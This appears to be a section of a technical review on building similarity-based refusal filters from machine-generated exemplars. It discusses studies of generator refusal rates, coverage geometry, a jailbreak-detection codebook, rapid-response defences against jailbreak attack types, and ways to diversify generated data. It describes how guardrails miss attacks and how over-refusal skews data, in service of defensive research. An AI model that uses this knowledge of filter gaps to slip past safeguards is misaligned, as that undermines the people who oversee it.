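Developers train most assistants to refuse harmful requests, and a request for an example of forbidden content can look harmful. In *PersonaHate* (2026), researchers directly asked three models for hateful text about 34 identity groups, to use as training data. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2% of the requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. These rates are a rough guide to what an operator would see today, because the models are no longer recent and the researchers detected refusals by looking for common phrases. The researchers warn that refusals can skew a dataset toward the groups and expressions a model will write about.

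Partial refusal is harder to notice than total refusal because it still produces some examples. If a generator refuses 20% of 500 requests on one subtopic and 98% of 500 requests on another, the operator gets 400 examples of the first and 10 of the second.

Refusal rates seem to depend on the subject. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had nine models rewrite hateful or offensive posts as harmless ones. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Rates were highest on the dataset with the most names of social groups, and the researchers think those names are the likely reason. Removing harm from a text is a different task from writing an exemplar, so the rates themselves may not carry over.

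A generator may also comply but write something milder than the operator wanted. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) replaced half of the training data for hate-speech classifiers with generated text. They measured performance by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are hateful. Across four datasets, a BERT-based classifier averaged 44.0 without any added text, 43.9 with text from GPT-4o, and 42.7 with text from a small version of GPT-4.1. It averaged 45.6 when the researchers translated existing examples into German and back.

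Li and colleagues suspect that the language models wrote fluent but neutral or diluted text. Their toxicity measurements cover two other generators, so this remains a hypothesis. If they are right, the softened exemplars in a similarity filter would lie closer to permitted requests, which increases false alarms, and further from the bluntest forbidden requests, which the filter could then miss.

Removing the refusals doesn't necessarily restore the variety. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 that no longer refuse requests to rewrite harmless sentences as toxic ones. The generated sets contained between 293 and 386 different insults, compared with 390 in the human-written data. Models trained on any of the generated sets were worse at cleaning up toxic text than models trained on the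 human-written data.

The researchers attribute the gaps to a small, repetitive vocabulary, but their counts support this more for some generators than for others. The most frequent insult accounts for 56% of the uses of the top five in Qwen3 32B's output, 41% in Llama 3 8B's and 42% in the human data. The researchers also didn't test filters or classifiers.

A generator can also leave a gap by complying too readily. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset of prompts and responses, initially had too few refusals among its responses because an early model, Mistral 7B, had answered so many harmful requests. Another model then wrote 5,200 refusals and redirections to make up for the shortage.

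None of these studies compares generated examples with real forbidden requests subtopic by subtopic, so it is unknown how much of a filter's coverage gap comes from refusals and how much from the other causes.

### Do real and generated data overlap?

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, examined what a generator must produce for a classifier trained on its output to work on real data. Write p(x) for the probability of an input x in real use and q(x) for its probability under the generator. In its simplest form, their condition is that some fixed number W satisfies

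p(x) ≤ W · q(x) for every x

A classifier trained on enough generated data also does well on real data if the generator can produce everything that occurs in reality and nothing is more than W times rarer in its output than in real use.

The main step of the proof also applies to a similarity filter. The filter's miss rate on real forbidden inputs is the sum of p(x) over the inputs it misses. This sum is at most W times the sum of q(x) over the same inputs, which is the filter's miss rate on the generator's output. If W is 4, a filter that misses 5% of generated exemplars therefore misses at most 20% of real forbidden inputs. But if one input accounts for 2% of real forbidden traffic and 0.01% of the generator's output, W is at least 200, and the limit for the same filter is useless because it exceeds 100%. If the generator never produces that input, no W satisfies the condition.

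Odunlami and colleagues also prove that, in that case, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated data and as wrong as possible on the real data that the generator never produces. Generating more data can't reveal these errors, because none of it comes from the region where they occur.

A classifier whose output changes only gradually from one input to the next is also right in a ball around each generated example it classifies correctly. Its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the share of real inputs outside all these balls. A similarity filter has caps instead of balls, and the share of real inputs outside them is the coverage gap.

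Odunlami and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic using 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four image generators produced 32,200 images from the descriptions. A classifier learned to tell the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets occupy mostly separate regions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. It misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones. If the two kinds of images overlapped much, their labels would have conflicted, and no classifier could have learned both. The researchers stress that ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 networks of different designs on generated images alone, the networks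 that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones. For the generator with the strongest relationship, errors on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in errors on real ones.

The mathematics applies to text as well as images, but the experiments are weaker evidence about text. The descriptions kept the subjects roughly the same, so the classifier may have relied on differences in rendering that people hardly notice. Generated prompts probably differ from human ones in style too, but this affects a similarity filter only as far as the embeddings reflect it.

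A language model that samples without cut-offs gives every possible sentence some probability, however small, so its output can't be strictly separate from real text. In practice, W may still be enormous, and cut-offs can reduce some probabilities to zero. The closest evidence from safety filters is that Class-RAG scores much lower on I2P++ prompts than on CoPro's generated prompts, though this doesn't show that generated and real prompts never overlap.

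### A rare subtopic

Several of these causes can act on the same subtopic. Suppose a generator would turn to a subtopic once in 200 draws but refuses to write the example 98% of the time. The probability of getting an example is then 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 per draw. The chance of having none after n independent draws is

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Draws | No example, probability 0.0001 | No example, probability 0 |
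|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 100% |

If a generator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an example of a subtopic on each independent draw, an operator who makes 10,000 draws still has a 37% chance of getting none. If the generator refuses every time, no number of draws helps. In either case, if the subtopic makes up 2% of real forbidden inputs and no other exemplar is close to them, its absence adds two percentage points to the coverage gap.

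The operator can't easily tell whether the generator rarely produces a subtopic or can't produce it at all, because its absence from a set of 10,000 exemplars would be unsurprising in either case. Even if each draw had a 0.0001 probability of producing the subtopic, about one in 20 sets of 30,000 draws would lack it, so its absence from a large set doesn't prove that the generator can't produce it.

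## Does adding more examples close the gap?

An operator can generate 30,000 exemplars almost as easily as 300. A larger set may include subtopics that the generator rarely writes about. But each exemplar covers only the inputs near it, and covering a region closely can take far more exemplars than an operator would expect.

### How many exemplars a region needs

A threshold of 0.6 covers every input whose embedding lies within a distance of 0.89 from the exemplar's, and a threshold of 0.9 covers every input within 0.45. An operator who raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 to refuse fewer permitted inputs therefore halves the radius that each exemplar covers.

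If the ball around each exemplar shrinks, the same exemplars leave gaps, so more are needed. On a line, two half-length segments can replace one segment. In a plane, four discs of half the radius have the same area as the original disc, but covering it takes seven because discs don't fit together without gaps. In d dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 1/2^d of the volume, so replacing one ball takes at least 2^d smaller ones. If d is 10, that is 1,024, and an operator with 500 exemplars might need about 512,000 to cover the same region.

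Here d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the texts vary. It is much smaller than the number of entries in an embedding. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) estimated a related quantity, for the variations of a given text that language models write, at about 15, and 2 to the power of 15 is 32,768. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the intrinsic dimension of some embeddings changes with the instruction that accompanies the text, so no single value of d applies to all filters.

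McMillan and colleagues analysed a method for making a synthetic version of a confidential dataset. Their bound on the distance between the two datasets shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of real examples and k measures the intrinsic dimension. With k = 15, ten times as many real examples lower the bound by only 14%.

These calculations give every part of the region equal weight, but real requests cluster, so a filter can reach high coverage long before its examples fill the space. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, studied the similar problem of choosing which images people should label when they can label only a few. In one illustration, they picked 5 points out of 600. A method that tried to leave no point far from an example picked outliers, while one that maximised coverage picked points in dense regions. Equilbey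 (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, also found that the distance to the most remote point was an unreliable guide to the quality of a selection. On two sets of images, keeping the average distance low gave better accuracy than choosing at random.

Yehuda and colleagues also proved a limit on the error rate of a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest example:

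error rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Adding examples can raise coverage, but it does not change purity, which is the share of inputs that have no differently labeled input within the chosen radius. Purity depends only on the radius and on how closely the classes mix. A smaller radius raises purity, but the operator then needs many more examples to keep the same coverage. The same trade-off applies to similarity filters.

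### Overlap and near-copies

In the two-dimensional filter with exemplars at 0° and 40° and a threshold of 0.9, the two arcs overlap, so together they cover 92° instead of 104°. A third exemplar at 20° would add nothing, one at −2° would add 2°, and one at 90° would add 50°.

Near-copies of stored exemplars add little coverage in any number of dimensions. If a new exemplar has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to a stored one, the angle between them is 2.6°, so the new exemplar can catch only inputs that the stored one missed by 2.6° or less.

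Returns also diminish when the exemplars are not copies of one another. Suppose each exemplar independently covers a random 1% of forbidden inputs. The first hundred then cover 63% of forbidden inputs on average, the second hundred add 23 percentage points, and the third hundred add 8. More generally, an exemplar never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a subset of that set.

Generated examples can be varied and still concentrate in the wrong places. McMillan and colleagues prove that common versions of the method they studied can miss a fixed share of the clusters in a dataset, even if the clusters are far apart. This happens because the step that chooses which generated examples to keep ignores where they are.

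### Permitted inputs in the covered region

Adding an exemplar never lowers a score, so at a fixed threshold the covered region can only grow, and the filter cannot distinguish growth over forbidden inputs from growth over permitted ones. In *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning*, Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) explain that a stored point fully determines the label within its radius, even when opposite examples are nearby, and has no influence beyond it. They consider such classifiers a natural way to flag candidates in tasks such as fraud detection, where missing a case has serious consequences. A refusal filter blocks whatever it flags, so false alarms matter more than they do in those tasks.

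### A codebook of 13,811 prompts

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested a plain similarity filter with 13,811 English exemplars, which they call a codebook. They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from the training set of a public dataset, prompt-injection-safety. They removed duplicates and very short or malformed prompts, then kept each remaining prompt only if at least one of two safety classifiers also labelled it unsafe.

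HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a security company's guide, recommends this dataset. It contains 60,000 prompts of three kinds: harmless prompts, prompt injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions) and direct requests for harmful behaviour. Neither HiddenLayer nor Alanova and colleagues state who or what wrote the prompts. The study is therefore good evidence about the effect of exemplar set size, but not about whether machine-generated exemplars do better or worse than human-written ones.

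Alanova and colleagues used four test sets. One consists of more prompts from the codebook's own dataset, and another mostly of attacks that follow familiar templates. The other two, JailbreakBench and Aegis2.0, contain more varied harms. The researchers also had two translation systems put the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, while the codebook stayed in English. They compared three embedding models. The recall figures below are for thresholds that refuse about 1% of permitted prompts:

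| Test set | AUC in English, bge-m3 | Recall in English, bge-m3 | Recall in English, multilingual-e5-large | Recall in English, jina-embeddings-v3 | Recall on translations, bge-m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook's own dataset | 0.829 | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% | 20–23% |
| Templated attacks | 0.993 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 14–21% |
| Aegis2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 5–6% |

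The paper gives a second AUC for JailbreakBench, 0.719, without explaining why the two figures differ. By either figure, the filter ranks these prompts much less reliably than the templated attacks.

With nearly 14,000 exemplars and a good embedding model, the filter caught attacks that resemble one another, even in translation. On Aegis2.0, it missed almost everything, and changing the embedding model barely helped. Public collections sometimes repackage one another's prompts, which could explain part of the success on templated attacks. HiddenLayer also warns that recall on old public attacks tends to be too high because developers have already built their defences around them.

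Recall was only 25.6% on prompts from the codebook's own source (first row), where an operator might expect the best results. The next experiment suggests that the codebook covers these forbidden prompts well but covers the permitted ones almost as well. A threshold high enough to let the permitted prompts through also lets through most of the forbidden ones.

### From a quarter of the codebook to all of it

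Alanova and colleagues repeated the test with smaller samples of the codebook. The English results are consistent with the single threshold of 0.66 that they propose for all languages. Each cell gives recall first and then the false-positive rate:

| Share of codebook | Codebook's own dataset | Templated attacks | JailbreakBench | Aegis2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.8% / 63.2% | 82.4% / 0.7% | 62% / 28% | 16.9% / 5.5% |
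| 50% | 96.4% / 71.0% | 89.1% / 1.2% | 68% / 41% | 21.6% / 8.2% |
| 100% | 98.1% / 80.1% | 94.0% / 1.8% | 80% / 55% | 28.8% / 11.8% |

Both rates rose in every column. On Aegis2.0, the first quarter of the codebook caught 16.9% of the forbidden prompts, and the other three quarters together added only 12 percentage points.

The number of additional permitted inputs refused in exchange for the extra recall varied widely. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are forbidden. If they resembled the templated attacks, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it would catch about 12 more forbidden inputs and refuse about 110 more permitted ones. If the traffic resembled Aegis2.0, the full codebook would also catch 12 more forbidden inputs but refuse about 620 more permitted ones. On traffic like the codebook's own dataset, it would catch 3 more forbidden inputs and refuse nearly 1,700 more permitted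 ones.

The fixed threshold makes it hard to tell how much the extra exemplars contributed, because lowering the threshold on a small codebook also raises both the catch rate and the false-positive rate. Alanova and colleagues don't compare codebooks at the same false-positive rate, which would be fairer, but their figures allow a rough comparison. On Aegis2.0, the full codebook caught 3.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.9% and 28.8% at 11.8%. A straight line between those points gives about 14% at a false-positive rate of 5.5%, where a quarter of the codebook caught 16.9%. The larger codebook therefore seems to have gained nothing on Aegis2.0 beyond what a lower threshold would have provided. It did help on the templated attacks, where the full codebook caught 91.9% at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while half of it caught 89.1% at 1.2%.

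At a fixed threshold, adding exemplars can't lower recall, because the full codebook contains every smaller sample. Yet reported recall drops in a few of the translated results. For the templated attacks in Russian, for example, it falls from 74.5% with three quarters of the codebook to 70.9% with all of it. The lower figure matches a result the paper reports elsewhere for a threshold of 0.70, so the rows probably mix two thresholds.

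No single threshold produces all the recall figures in the earlier table. With bge-m3 in English, holding false positives to about 1% required a threshold of 0.68 for the templated attacks and about 0.8 for the other three sets. At 0.66, the filter refused 1.8% of the permitted prompts in one set and 80.1% in another. An operator has to pick one threshold for traffic that may resemble any of these sets.

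### Which threshold stopped the attacks

Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models and counted successful attacks. On average, the filter reduced successful attacks by 96.2% on the codebook's own dataset, 50.0% on the templated attacks, 43.7% on JailbreakBench and 18.6% on Aegis2.0.

The 96.2% can't come from a threshold that refuses only 1% of permitted prompts, because the filter catches just 20% to 26% of the attacks at that setting. The detailed counts imply a much lower threshold. For one model and one Russian translation, 5 attacks succeeded with the filter on, which was 62.5% of the prompts that got through. The filter therefore let through only 8 of 500 prompts and refused 98%. In the English test of codebook sizes, 98% recall came with a false-positive rate of 80%, so the filter that stopped nearly all the attacks would probably have refused most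 permitted prompts in that dataset as well.

With the same model and translation, the filter refused about 72% of the templated attack prompts but prevented only 53% of the successful attacks, because the prompts it missed were more likely to succeed than the ones it caught. Recall gives every forbidden input the same weight, so a filter can have good recall and still let through a large share of the inputs that do harm.

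### Generated variants of known cases

The codebook study varied the number of exemplars but not how they were produced. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the examples to see how quickly a defence could adapt to a new type of attack after seeing only one or a few cases. For each of six attack types, the model wrote up to 1,000 variants that kept the method of an observed case but changed its goal. The team then tested several defences on new attacks of the same types and on modified versions of them.

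The best defence was a guard model, Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on the variants and on harmless prompts. The attack success rate fell from 12% with one observed case per type and no variants to about 1.3% with the maximum number of variants. The variants only about halved the success rate against an embedding-based classifier.

This experiment tests variety more than training set size, because Peng and colleagues repeated their examples to reach the same size whenever they had fewer than 1,000 variants per type. With no variants, the guard model trained on the same case repeatedly. The drop from 12% to 1.3% is therefore evidence that variety helps, which fits the geometric argument that copies add nothing.

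The embedding classifier is closer to a similarity filter than the guard model is, but it uses logistic regression instead of the nearest-exemplar rule. It draws one flat boundary between the embeddings of roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and those of 6,000 harmless prompts. It probably gained less than the guard model because its embeddings are fixed, whereas fine-tuning can change how the guard model represents a text. A similarity filter with a general-purpose embedding model has the same limitation. The embedding classifier also lost more of its accuracy on modified attacks than the guard model did.

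Peng and colleagues tested generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Attacks on the guard model succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though the decline was not steady, and the other defences hardly improved. The researchers suggest that the variety of a generator's output and how readily it writes harmful text may matter, along with its general ability.

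Some variants failed. One was supposed to ask for something dangerous but asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. A classifier that learns from thousands of examples may tolerate a few such mistakes, but in a similarity filter each one becomes an exemplar and can make the filter refuse every harmless request near it. Checking the generated variants therefore becomes more important as the set grows.

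### Later work on stored examples

Since then, researchers have worked on making each example cover more requests and on keeping the set up to date. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) describes a defence that summarises a request's strategy in abstract terms and compares the summary with stored ones. If it works as intended, one stored summary can cover many wordings that would otherwise need separate examples. Requests that match no stored summary go to a classifier instead of passing automatically.

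A few examples may be enough for a narrow type of attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that looks up stored safety examples of the same type as the incoming attack. For two of the three new types tested, the system found matching examples almost every time once the store held 8 to 16 of that type. This result measures whether the lookup finds the right type among stored attacks, which is easier than separating attacks from permitted requests.

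Retraining can be quick. *AdaptiveGuard*, which learns from inputs it flags as unusual, needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new type of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) criticises both approaches. A system that stores past attacks has to encounter an attack before storing it, and generalises weakly to variants. A system that learns only from unusual inputs may never learn from harmful requests that look ordinary. The paper proposes looking for the guardrail's failures in live traffic, with a small amount of human confirmation. Alanova and colleagues similarly recommend updating their codebook by grouping the forbidden prompts that the filter missed, checking candidates for new exemplars, and refreshing the set periodically.

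*GuardrailAgent* (2026) fully automates the updates. The system searches for new public attack datasets at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and uses popularity as a rough sign of quality. This keeps the store growing, but popular datasets can be narrow. HiddenLayer advises against using a contest dataset of 602,000 prompts because a large portion try to make a model output the same short phrase.

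### When quantity helps

An operator can test whether a larger exemplar set is better by resetting the threshold so that the filter refuses the same share of permitted inputs as before, then comparing recall. Without the reset, recall can't fall, so the larger set would look at least as good even if the new exemplars were random sentences.

By this standard, more exemplars help when they add meanings or wordings that the set lacks and few permitted inputs are similar to them. The templated attacks are an example. Latent Guard's accuracy dropped sharply with a shorter concept list, which suggests that adding distinct concepts helps too. Near-copies don't help, and running the generator for longer can't add content that it never writes. Where forbidden and permitted inputs are close together, as in the codebook's own dataset, even new and varied exemplars mostly add false alarms. The operator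 then needs a better embedding model, permitted examples for comparison or a second check.

An operator can also reduce a large generated set to its most useful examples. Yehuda and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly picks the example that covers the most inputs not yet covered. For a given number of examples, it always covers at least 63% as much of the sample it works on as the best possible selection would. If that sample comes from the generator, however, the selected examples cover the generator's output, which may have little in common with what people type.

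## Which ways of generating examples widen coverage?

If a generator leaves out part of a category, the operator has to change how the examples are generated. Researchers have tried giving more detailed instructions, generating larger batches, setting rules about where new examples may lie, starting from real texts, and directly changing the model's internal activity. Most judged the results by training a classifier on the generated examples.

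Results from classifiers are an uncertain guide to a similarity filter, because a classifier can generalise beyond its examples. Suppose a classifier is trained on the two-dimensional filter's exemplars at 0° and 40°, along with permitted examples at 150° and 180°. If it draws its boundary halfway between the two groups, at 95°, it catches the forbidden input at 90° without having seen anything close to it, although it also refuses the permitted input at −45°. With a threshold of 0.9, the similarity filter reaches only to 66° and misses the input at 90°. Generated examples can improve a classifier by helping to place its boundary, but in a similarity filter each one helps only with inputs inside its own cap.

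### Dividing the policy into dimensions

A language model asked simply for an example of a violation tends to choose a typical situation. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi take that choice away from the model. The model first reads the policy and a few unlabeled examples, then lists the dimensions along which cases can differ. For each dimension, it writes out several possible values with their probabilities. The software then draws a dimension, one of its values and a label at random, and prompts the model for a borderline case that fits all three.

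Within a dimension, a rare value comes up as often as a common one. Suppose a policy forbids fraud, one dimension is the type of victim, and the model lists ten types, including charities. If an undirected generator writes about charities once in 200 examples, a set of 1,000 contains about five. If the software draws the victim type for each example from the list, about 100 of the 1,000 concern charities. But the same model proposes the dimensions and values, so the set still lacks any type of victim that the model never lists.

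Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four policies with GPT-5-mini and fine-tuned smaller models on them. On test sets of 112 to 200 cases that people had written or labeled, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy was 52% to 80% before fine-tuning and 87% to 96% after. GPT-5-mini scored 73% to 94%.

Mazza and Levi also measured coverage directly by having a language model rate the relevance of each value to each test case from 0 to 1. They counted a case as covered if at least one value scored above 0.5. Coverage and accuracy both rose as they added values, with accuracy rising quickly at first and then levelling off. This coverage measure has the same form as the nearest-exemplar rule, but it uses a language model's ratings instead of cosine similarity. A filter could still miss a covered case, because a value can be relevant to a request that shares no wording with any exemplar written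 for that value.

Drawing values evenly should help a similarity filter if the values change the subject or the situation. The borderline cases are less suitable for such a filter. One of the four policies tells a customer-service agent to redirect any user who sends the same message three times. In one generated case, a user asks whether adding legs to a bet raises the payout, then whether adding them lowers it, and then whether removing them lowers it. The questions share most of their words but don't repeat one another. A classifier can learn this distinction, but a general-purpose embedding may barely reflect it, so a stored violation could also match conversations that comply.

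The production guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* generates examples differently for new forms of attack and new subjects. When it fails on a new form, its generator learns the form from at least 30 examples and applies it to stored requests from ten categories of harm, so the new data span all ten. When it fails on a new subject, the generator imitates the examples and varies the topic only within their category, for instance from poker to baccarat. The operator therefore has to discover each missing category before the generator can produce examples for it.

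### Asking for twenty examples at once

A model that writes 20 examples in one reply can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do when it writes each example in a separate request without access to the earlier ones. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, compared the two methods on software requirements, which are short statements of what a program must do. For each of four classification tasks, GPT-4.1-nano wrote 500 examples per label, either one or 20 at a time. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on each set and tested it on real requirements.

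They also tried to optimise the prompt. One copy of the model wrote examples, another criticised them, and the first revised the prompt in response. After three rounds, the software kept the prompt whose examples lay furthest apart in embedding space. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the classes:

| Task | One per request | Twenty per request | Twenty, optimised prompt | Human-written training data |
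|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.685 |
| Quality requirements | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.609 | 0.688 |
| Functional requirements | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.750 | 0.845 |
| Types of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.448 | 0.372 |

Asking for 20 examples at once improved every score. It also reduced the average cosine similarity between examples by 22% to 28%, such as from 0.372 to 0.268 for defects. The drop in similarity is among the results most likely to carry over to a similarity filter, because El-Hajjami and Salinesi measured it on the examples themselves, before any classifier was involved. But it doesn't show that the new examples covered missing subtopics, because a set of 500 takes 25 separate requests, and each reply could start with the same typical cases.

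The optimised prompt helped two tasks and harmed the other two, which is a warning against using diversity as the only goal. The software had selected the prompt for diversity, but average similarity barely changed, going from 0.293 to 0.290 for security and from 0.268 to 0.276 for defects. Repeated phrases became 10% to 19% less frequent, so the examples gained new wording but apparently little new meaning. This may be because the software scored each batch separately rather than the whole set.

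Generated data beat human-written data on two tasks, but the comparison favours the generator. For defects, the classifier learned from about 92 unevenly distributed real examples, compared with 3,000 balanced generated ones. Human-written examples did better on the two tasks with the most real data. El-Hajjami and Salinesi regard size and balance as legitimate advantages of generation. That is reasonable for training a classifier, but neither is an advantage by itself in a similarity filter.

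### A constitution, translations and paraphrases

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic generated training data from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote queries for every category, and another model removed any refusals. The team then varied the form of each example while keeping its meaning, mainly by translating and paraphrasing it, and sometimes combined several changes.

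At a fixed false-positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more attacks as the team added training data and, in a second experiment, as it added more kinds of transformation. The second experiment used a quarter of the training data, apparently at every step, so its gain probably came from variety rather than the amount of data.

Translated examples should help a similarity filter if its embedding model separates a request from its translations, as text-embedding-3-large did in API7's test. With bge-m3, which didn't, they would mostly duplicate the originals. Close paraphrases add less, because the models in that test already caught all of them in English. To cover requests that express the same goal in unrelated words, a generator has to describe the goal differently or place it in a new situation.

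Neither translating nor paraphrasing can add a subject that the constitution's writers left out.

### Placing examples at a distance

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), a method from the bank Capital One, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, to control where new examples lie. The first of its two steps fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B to take an existing example's embedding and category and write a text with a similar embedding. The embedding doesn't determine the text completely, so the model produces a variation instead of a copy.

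The first step keeps new examples close to old ones. In the second step, another model, Mixtral 8x7B, transforms the examples to make them less similar to the originals. An embedding model checks that the similarity between each new text and its original is below a set limit, while a language model checks that the category is unchanged and that the text follows the instructions. If a text fails, the checking model explains why and the generator tries again.

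Rad and colleagues started with 600 examples per category from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard. They added 600 per category in the first step and 1,200 more in the second. For comparison, they trained on a set of the same final size whose second batch had not gone through the checks. These are the F1 scores on the datasets' own test prompts:

| Dataset and classifier | Original examples | After first step | After both steps | Both steps, second unchecked |
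|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The first step brought larger gains than the second in all four rows, but it also doubled the training set, and the experiment did not test 600 ordinary generated examples for comparison. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because their sets are the same size, and there the checks added one to five points. On BeaverTails with ModernBERT, adding unchecked examples gave worse results than stopping after the first step.

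For a similarity filter, the order of importance is probably reversed, with the second step mattering more than the first. Examples from the first step lie close to old ones and may add little coverage, while the second step's distance check enforces the separation the filter needs. An operator should run that check with the filter's own embedding model and compare each new text with the whole exemplar set. Rad and colleagues compare each new text only with its original, so it could still be a near-copy of another exemplar.

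### Rewriting real texts

Real texts already contain the variety that generators lack. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) keeps that variety by having a language model rewrite each text instead of inventing new ones. In one test, Gemini Pro 1.5 removed the toxic content from 100,000 pairs of messages from a 4chan board known for offensive posts and kept the rest. The same model also invented 100,000 short conversations from a prompt alone.

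The researchers compared samples of 10,000 texts from each set. The average distance between embeddings was 1.1 for the rewritten messages and 0.99 for the invented conversations. If the embeddings have length 1, these distances equal cosine similarities of about 0.4 and 0.5. The original messages scored 0.0037 on a measure of shared two-word phrases, the rewritten ones 0.0038, and the invented ones 0.012, about three times as high. A map of the embeddings showed several dense clusters among the invented conversations and none in the other two sets. Some of this difference may come from the task, because the prompt was for ordinary conversations rather than the subjects of a political message board.

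The variety should carry over to an exemplar set, since Jiang and colleagues measured it without a classifier. The difficulty is that their method removes unwanted content, while an exemplar has to keep its forbidden meaning. An operator could instead use rewriting to remove personal information from real forbidden requests, which privacy rules may otherwise prevent them from storing. In a test on more than 20,000 sentences with 108 kinds of personal data, rewriting removed 99% of the personal details, compared with 53% for a commercial detection service. It also changed fewer harmless numbers by mistake. The researchers didn't check whether an anonymised request stays close to similar requests in an embedding space, but an operator could measure that easily.

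Texts with the harm removed by the model could also serve as permitted examples on the same subjects, like the harmless counterparts in Latent Guard. But the method covers only content that people have already sent, so it can't prepare a filter for a new kind of request.

Even when there are too few real texts to rewrite, generated texts can be compared with them. In Lakara and colleagues' method, one model writes examples and a second tries to distinguish them from real data. If it can't, the generated texts probably resemble real ones in the features the second model uses. But the generator may be writing only one kind of realistic text, so this comparison is a better check on style than on coverage.

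### Changing the model

Changing the generator is another way to get different examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open models, each of which wrote pairs of risky and harmless texts. This widens coverage only if the models omit different things, but *CreativityNeuro* found in a word-naming test that models tend to favour the same answers.

An operator with access to a model's internal activity can also change it directly. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared this with prompting. They took 128 pairs of texts, with one violating text x⁺ and one compliant text x⁻ in each pair. A layer of the model represents each text as a list of numbers h, and the simplest of their four methods averages the differences:

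v = (1/128) Σᵢ ( h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) )

While the model writes, the software repeatedly adds λv to h, which pushes the text toward the violation more strongly as λ increases.

The team generated answers that were unfaithful to a source text, toxic, false or sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or agreed too readily. They substituted these for the real violations in a training set, trained a detector and tested it on real examples. For each concept, they tried four steering methods at seven strengths, or 28 settings. These are the detectors' AUCs:

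| Concept | Real violations | Prompted violations | Steered violations, best setting | Settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four concepts, but most steering settings did worse than prompting. Deshpande and colleagues count 41 successes in 136 settings, or 30%. The 136 settings include 24 extra ones for unfaithfulness, the concept on which steering worked best, and 12 of those succeeded. Without the extra settings, the success rate is 26%.

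Even three out of four overstates steering's advantage, because the table compares the best of 28 steering results on the test set with a single prompted run. An operator has to choose a setting before seeing the test results. If Deshpande and colleagues had chosen the setting with the best validation score for each concept, steering would have won only on sycophancy and unfaithfulness.

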